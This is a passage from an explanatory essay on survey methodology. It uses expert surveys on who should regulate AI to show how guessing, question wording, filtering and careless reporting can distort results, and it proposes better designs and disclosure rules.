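We can still work out how much guessing it would take to change a particular result. If *u* is the proportion of respondents who guess, then:

observed share = (1 − *u*) × share among people with views + *u* × share among guessers

Rearranging this gives the figure we would like to know:

share among people with views = (observed share − *u* × share among guessers) ÷ (1 − *u*)

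In the 2023 Axios survey, whose results Syracuse University published in full, the professors had seven answers to choose from. If guessers spread evenly over all seven, each answer would get a seventh of the guesses. Two of the answers got only 3% in total, so guesses can't have added more than 3% to any answer, and at most 7 × 3% = 21% of the professors were guessing. (This limit is approximate, because 3% is only about six people.)

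The table below assumes that 21% of the professors really were guessing. This is hypothetical, as are all the corrected figures in it.

| If the 21% who guess choose... | New department | Global body or treaty | Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the same proportions as everyone else (the published result) | 37% | 22% | 16% |
| Evenly among all seven answers | 43% | 24% | 16% |
| Evenly among these three answers | 38% | 19% | 11% |
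| Only the new department | 20% | 28% | 20% |

If the guesses are evenly spread, the department's support among people with views is (37 − 3) ÷ 0.79 = 43%, and its lead is larger than the published one. If all the guessers ticked the department, its support is (37 − 21) ÷ 0.79 = 20%, and the treaty leads. Both cases have the same number of guessers, so what guessers pick matters as much as how many there are. Both cases are also extreme, because a guesser is less likely to tick "AI should not be regulated" than "Department of AI", but it would be strange if every guesser ticked the same answer.

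The department's published lead is 15 points. If fewer than 15% of the professors were guessing, no pattern of guesses could have created that lead. If 30% were guessing, the guessers would have to favour the department over the global body by more than 50 points to have reversed the true order. If half were guessing, a gap of just over 30 points would be enough, such as 56% to 25%.

The claim at the top of Syracuse University's press release, that a majority of the experts wanted a new federal agency or a global organisation, is more fragile. It is true of the published figures, which are 37% and 22%, or 59% together. If the guesses were evenly spread, the share rises to 67%. If they all went to the federal agency, it falls below half, to 48%.

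The professors' rejection of self-regulation would hold even if many more of them had been guessing. Only 3% chose the private sector. Even if half of all the professors had been guessing and no guessers chose the private sector, it would still have been the first choice of only 6% of the professors with views.

### A better survey, step by step

A new survey could replace these assumptions with measurements. The researchers would need to add seven things, most of them cheap.

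Before the experts choose, a familiarity question should ask what they know about institutions rather than about AI. Specific questions, such as "Have you ever worked for or advised a regulator?", work best because they leave less room for exaggeration than "How familiar are you with AI governance?" However, people who have just claimed to know a subject may feel obliged to have an opinion on it.

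Researchers could also include an invented agency to catch overclaiming. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main professional body for American pollsters, tells its members in *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) not to mislead participants unnecessarily. Including one invented name seems defensible if researchers explain it at the end of the survey. But experts who feel tricked may not answer the next survey.

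**2. No-opinion options.** Survey designers should offer separate answers for experts who know too little about the options, those who know them but can't decide, and those who find the question too vague. They should then ask these experts which way they lean, and report those leanings separately. This adds one question for some respondents, and a few busy experts will choose "no opinion" to finish sooner.

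**3. Neutral descriptions.** Describe each institution in about the same number of words, and cover the same points each time. For example:

- *New federal department:* Congress would have to pass a law to create it and decide its powers. It could regulate companies that operate in the United States.
- *Treaty organisation:* Governments would have to negotiate a treaty to create it and decide its powers. It could regulate only through the countries that join.

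A supporter of each option should check the wording, because a description that sounds neutral to the researchers may sound slanted to someone who prefers one of the options. Descriptions also change what the survey measures, because an expert who learns something from them is no longer just reporting an existing opinion.

**4. Random order.** Each respondent should see the institutions in a random order, with the no-opinion options always at the end. This is easy to do online, and it makes guesses less harmful because people who tick the first acceptable answer won't all tick the same one. It doesn't help with guessers who read the whole list and pick the most impressive name.

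**5. Two wordings.** A survey can test the effect of wording with a split-sample experiment. For example, half the respondents could see a list that divides up the US government, and the other half a list that divides up the international bodies. This is the most expensive step because it needs a large sample.

**6. Strength and reasons.** After the expert chooses, the survey should ask whether she would object if the government picked her second choice instead, and have her explain her answer in a few sentences. Asking for reasons before the choice might change it.

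Experts will write a lot if researchers ask them to. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who make forecasts about AI for the Forecasting Research Institute. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote more than 460,000 words of explanation over the first three surveys, with $200 prizes for some of the best explanations. But someone has to read all these explanations, and a good reason doesn't prove that an expert's opinion will last.

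**7. Researchers should retest about 100 of the experts** a month or more later, using the same wording and a new random order, without showing them their earlier answers. If a third of those invited don't reply, researchers will need to invite 150.

The retest gives a rough estimate of *u*. Suppose that everyone with a view repeats it, and that guessers pick each answer as often as the 2023 professors did. Two guesses by the same person would then match about 24% of the time, so:

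*u* = share who change their answer ÷ 0.76

If 25 out of 100 experts change their answer, about 33% of the 100 were guessing. With only 100 people, the true figure could be from about 22% to 44%. The estimate will be too high if some people really changed their minds, and too low if some guessers always pick the same respectable answer. If all the guessers did this, as in the last row of the table above, the retest wouldn't detect any of them.

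### How many experts a wording test needs

To compare two wordings, researchers need enough people in each half to tell a real difference from chance. The usual formula is:

people per version = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares who choose an option under each wording. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a difference of 10 points, such as 45% and 55%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.495 ÷ 0.01, or about 390 people per version and 780 in total. If one in ten experts replies, researchers would need to invite about 7,800. Detecting a difference of 5 points takes about four times as many people.

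Most expert surveys on AI governance are much smaller than this. For results near 50%, the smallest difference that a survey can reliably detect is roughly 2.8 divided by the square root of the total number of respondents:

| Survey | Respondents | Smallest difference it could reliably detect |
|---|---|---|
| Schuett and colleagues | 51 | 39 points |
| Field | 111 | 27 points |
| Axios | 213 | 19 points |
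| Brandt and Segal | 362 | 15 points |
| Zhang and colleagues | 524 | 12 points |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 | 4 points |

The gap between "forbid" and "not allow" in the American experiments was more than 20 points. A survey the size of Axios's could probably have detected an effect that large, but it would usually have missed one of 10 points. A small survey that finds no difference between two wordings is therefore only weak evidence that the wording has no effect.

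Several research teams could use the same two wordings and combine their results. A single team could also show some experts the second wording in the retest, which takes fewer people because each person's two answers are compared with each other. The other experts would have to see the original wording again, so that the researchers could separate the effect of the wording from the changes people make when they answer the same question twice.

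AI-generated answers don't solve the shortage of experts. Under the 2026 version of AAPOR's code, simulated respondents aren't participants, and researchers shouldn't use the word "survey" for data created by AI.

A team that can reach only 50 specialists should probably skip the wording experiment. It would learn more by asking five or ten of them to think aloud while they answer a draft of the question. Thinking aloud will often show that someone misread the question and why, but not how many people did. AAPOR's guide to best practice (2022) includes testing before the survey starts.

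### The case against heavy filtering

Counting only the experts who are familiar with institutions would remove many guesses, but it could also make the result worse.

In the invented example with 200 researchers, a perfect filter would remove all 80 guessers. That leaves 52 people for the department and 68 for the treaty, so the department's share falls from 46% to 43%. This is further from the 50% it would get if everyone were informed, because the random guesses had diluted the industry researchers' advantage and the filter restores it in full.

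*Opinion Polls, Information Effects and Political Equality* reports that in surveys of the public, poorly informed people choose "no opinion" more often and answer more randomly when they answer. Small groups with many well-informed members can therefore have a large influence on the results. Since well-informed people also tend to be richer, polls can make economically conservative views look more common than they are. Among AI experts, those who know the most about regulators may be the ones whose employers deal with regulators, and these experts also have the most at stake.

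A strict filter can also remove well-informed people. An expert who spent two years at a regulator might think a licensing agency is probably the best option, but know that a lot depends on its budget and legal powers. If asked whether she has a firm opinion, she might say no, while a colleague who read one article about a treaty last week might say yes. The survey would then count his view and discard hers, although hers would be far more useful to an official. The Swedish survey on nuclear power suggests that filters do discard real opinions in this way.

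Filtering also shrinks samples that are already small. If a third of 213 professors passed the filter, 71 would be left, and the margin of sampling error would grow from about 7 percentage points to about 12. Researchers could also be tempted to choose the cut-off after seeing which one gives the clearest result.

It is usually better to ask everyone, let them decline, and publish the results for each level of familiarity. Readers who think only experienced people should count can then look at that group's results, and other readers can see the answers a filter would have removed. A filter makes more sense for a narrow question about how an existing law works, because someone who has never heard of the law can't contribute much.

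### When the report answers a different question

Researchers can still report a well-designed survey badly. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is an example, although the question was about forecasts, not who should govern AI.

Murphy and colleagues described three scenarios for AI in 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. They asked the experts what percentage of the panel would choose each one in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. In the first version of the paper, released in November 2025, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of a world that most closely resembled the rapid scenario.

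A reader, Yarrow Bouchard, spotted the mistake, and the blogger titotal explained it in detail on the EA Forum, a discussion site. The researchers had mixed up three questions:

| Question | Where it appeared |
|---|---|
| How likely is it that progress will be rapid? | The text of the paper |
| How likely is it that the panel will choose "rapid"? | A footnote |
| What percentage of the panel will choose "rapid"? | The survey itself |

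An expert's forecast of the panel's vote can differ considerably from her own probability of the outcome. For example, an expert might think there is a 23% chance of rapid progress, and expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. (These numbers are adapted from titotal's example.) Her best estimate of the panel's vote is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%. A report that presented this as her probability of rapid progress would be 13 points too high.

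The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the paper, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended the question on the grounds that they will be able to check forecasts of the panel's vote in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". They added that the error didn't greatly affect the paper's main findings, and titotal agreed that it didn't invalidate the rest of the report.

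The correction fixed the sentence but not the data, because some respondents may have misread the question. It was more than three pages long, mostly describing the scenarios, and didn't end with a reminder of what to estimate. One respondent, an experienced forecaster, admitted misreading it. Nobody knows how many others did, so it is unclear exactly what the 23% means. To avoid this, titotal suggests asking people directly how likely rapid progress is, and adding a separate question whose answers researchers can check later.

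Another criticism was about the answer choices. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objects that even the slowest scenario assumed a lot of progress, including household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Whether or not that was a reasonable forecast, people who expected less had no answer that fitted their view. Professors who wanted an existing agency to regulate AI had the same problem in 2023.

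A governance survey could easily mix up what experts want, what they expect, and what they think other experts want. The same expert could say that a treaty organisation should regulate AI, that Congress will, and that most AI experts would choose a new department. Only her first answer should be reported as what experts want.

### What to publish, and how to word it

If expert statements in the news influence public opinion, careless wording that overstates the results of an expert survey could change the views of people who never see the questionnaire. Page and Shapiro found that such statements often came before very large changes in American public opinion, and they asked who decides which experts are worth listening to.

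AAPOR's *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026) already sets a minimum standard for what researchers should publish with their results. They should give the exact wording of the questions and answer options, and anything people were shown beforehand that might have influenced them. They should also say who paid for the research, when it took place, how they recruited people, and whether they excluded or replaced any data. If the sample wasn't random, they shouldn't give a margin of error unless they explain the statistical model behind it. The margin-of-error rule applies to many expert surveys, including those where the researchers choose which specialists to invite.

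A survey could meet all these standards and still mislead people. The standards don't require a no-opinion option, and AAPOR's code leaves advice on good design to other documents. The code tells members not to suggest more confidence than their data justify, but leaves much to their judgment. The international equivalent, the World Association for Public Opinion Research's (WAPOR) *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2021), states that membership doesn't guarantee that a researcher follows the code.

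For surveys about institutions, four more rules would help. In the table, only the figures in the first row are real.

| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the actual question | "Experts want a Department of AI." | "Asked to pick one of seven answers, 37% of 213 computer science professors chose a new 'Department of AI'." |
| Keep people with no opinion in the total | "Half of experts want a new agency." | "40% of experts chose a new agency, 40% chose something else, and 20% said they didn't know enough to choose." |
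| Give the range across wordings | "45% of experts want a new agency." | "Between 38% and 52% of experts chose a new agency, depending on whether the question mentioned that Congress would have to create it." |
| Show results by familiarity | "45% of experts want a new agency." | "30% of experts who had worked with a regulator chose a new agency, compared with 48% of those who hadn't." |

Counting everyone who was asked, including those who gave no opinion, matters most when many people decline to answer. If only 80% give an opinion, "half of experts" may mean half of that 80%, which is 40% of everyone asked. Researchers can publish both figures, but the one that counts everyone should come first.

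Researchers should decide which answers to combine before they see the results, and publish the separate figures next to the total. Syracuse University combined the answers for the department and the global organisation. Combining the three US government answers instead would also have produced a majority, but for a different policy.

Under AAPOR's code, researchers should correct mistakes publicly, in a place as similar as possible to where they first appeared. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected both its paper and its post on the EA Forum. But copies of the first version are still online, with the original claim that experts saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

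The accurate version is short enough for a headline: "A new department is computer scientists' top choice to regulate AI, at 37%." Readers can see from the figure that most of the professors chose something else.
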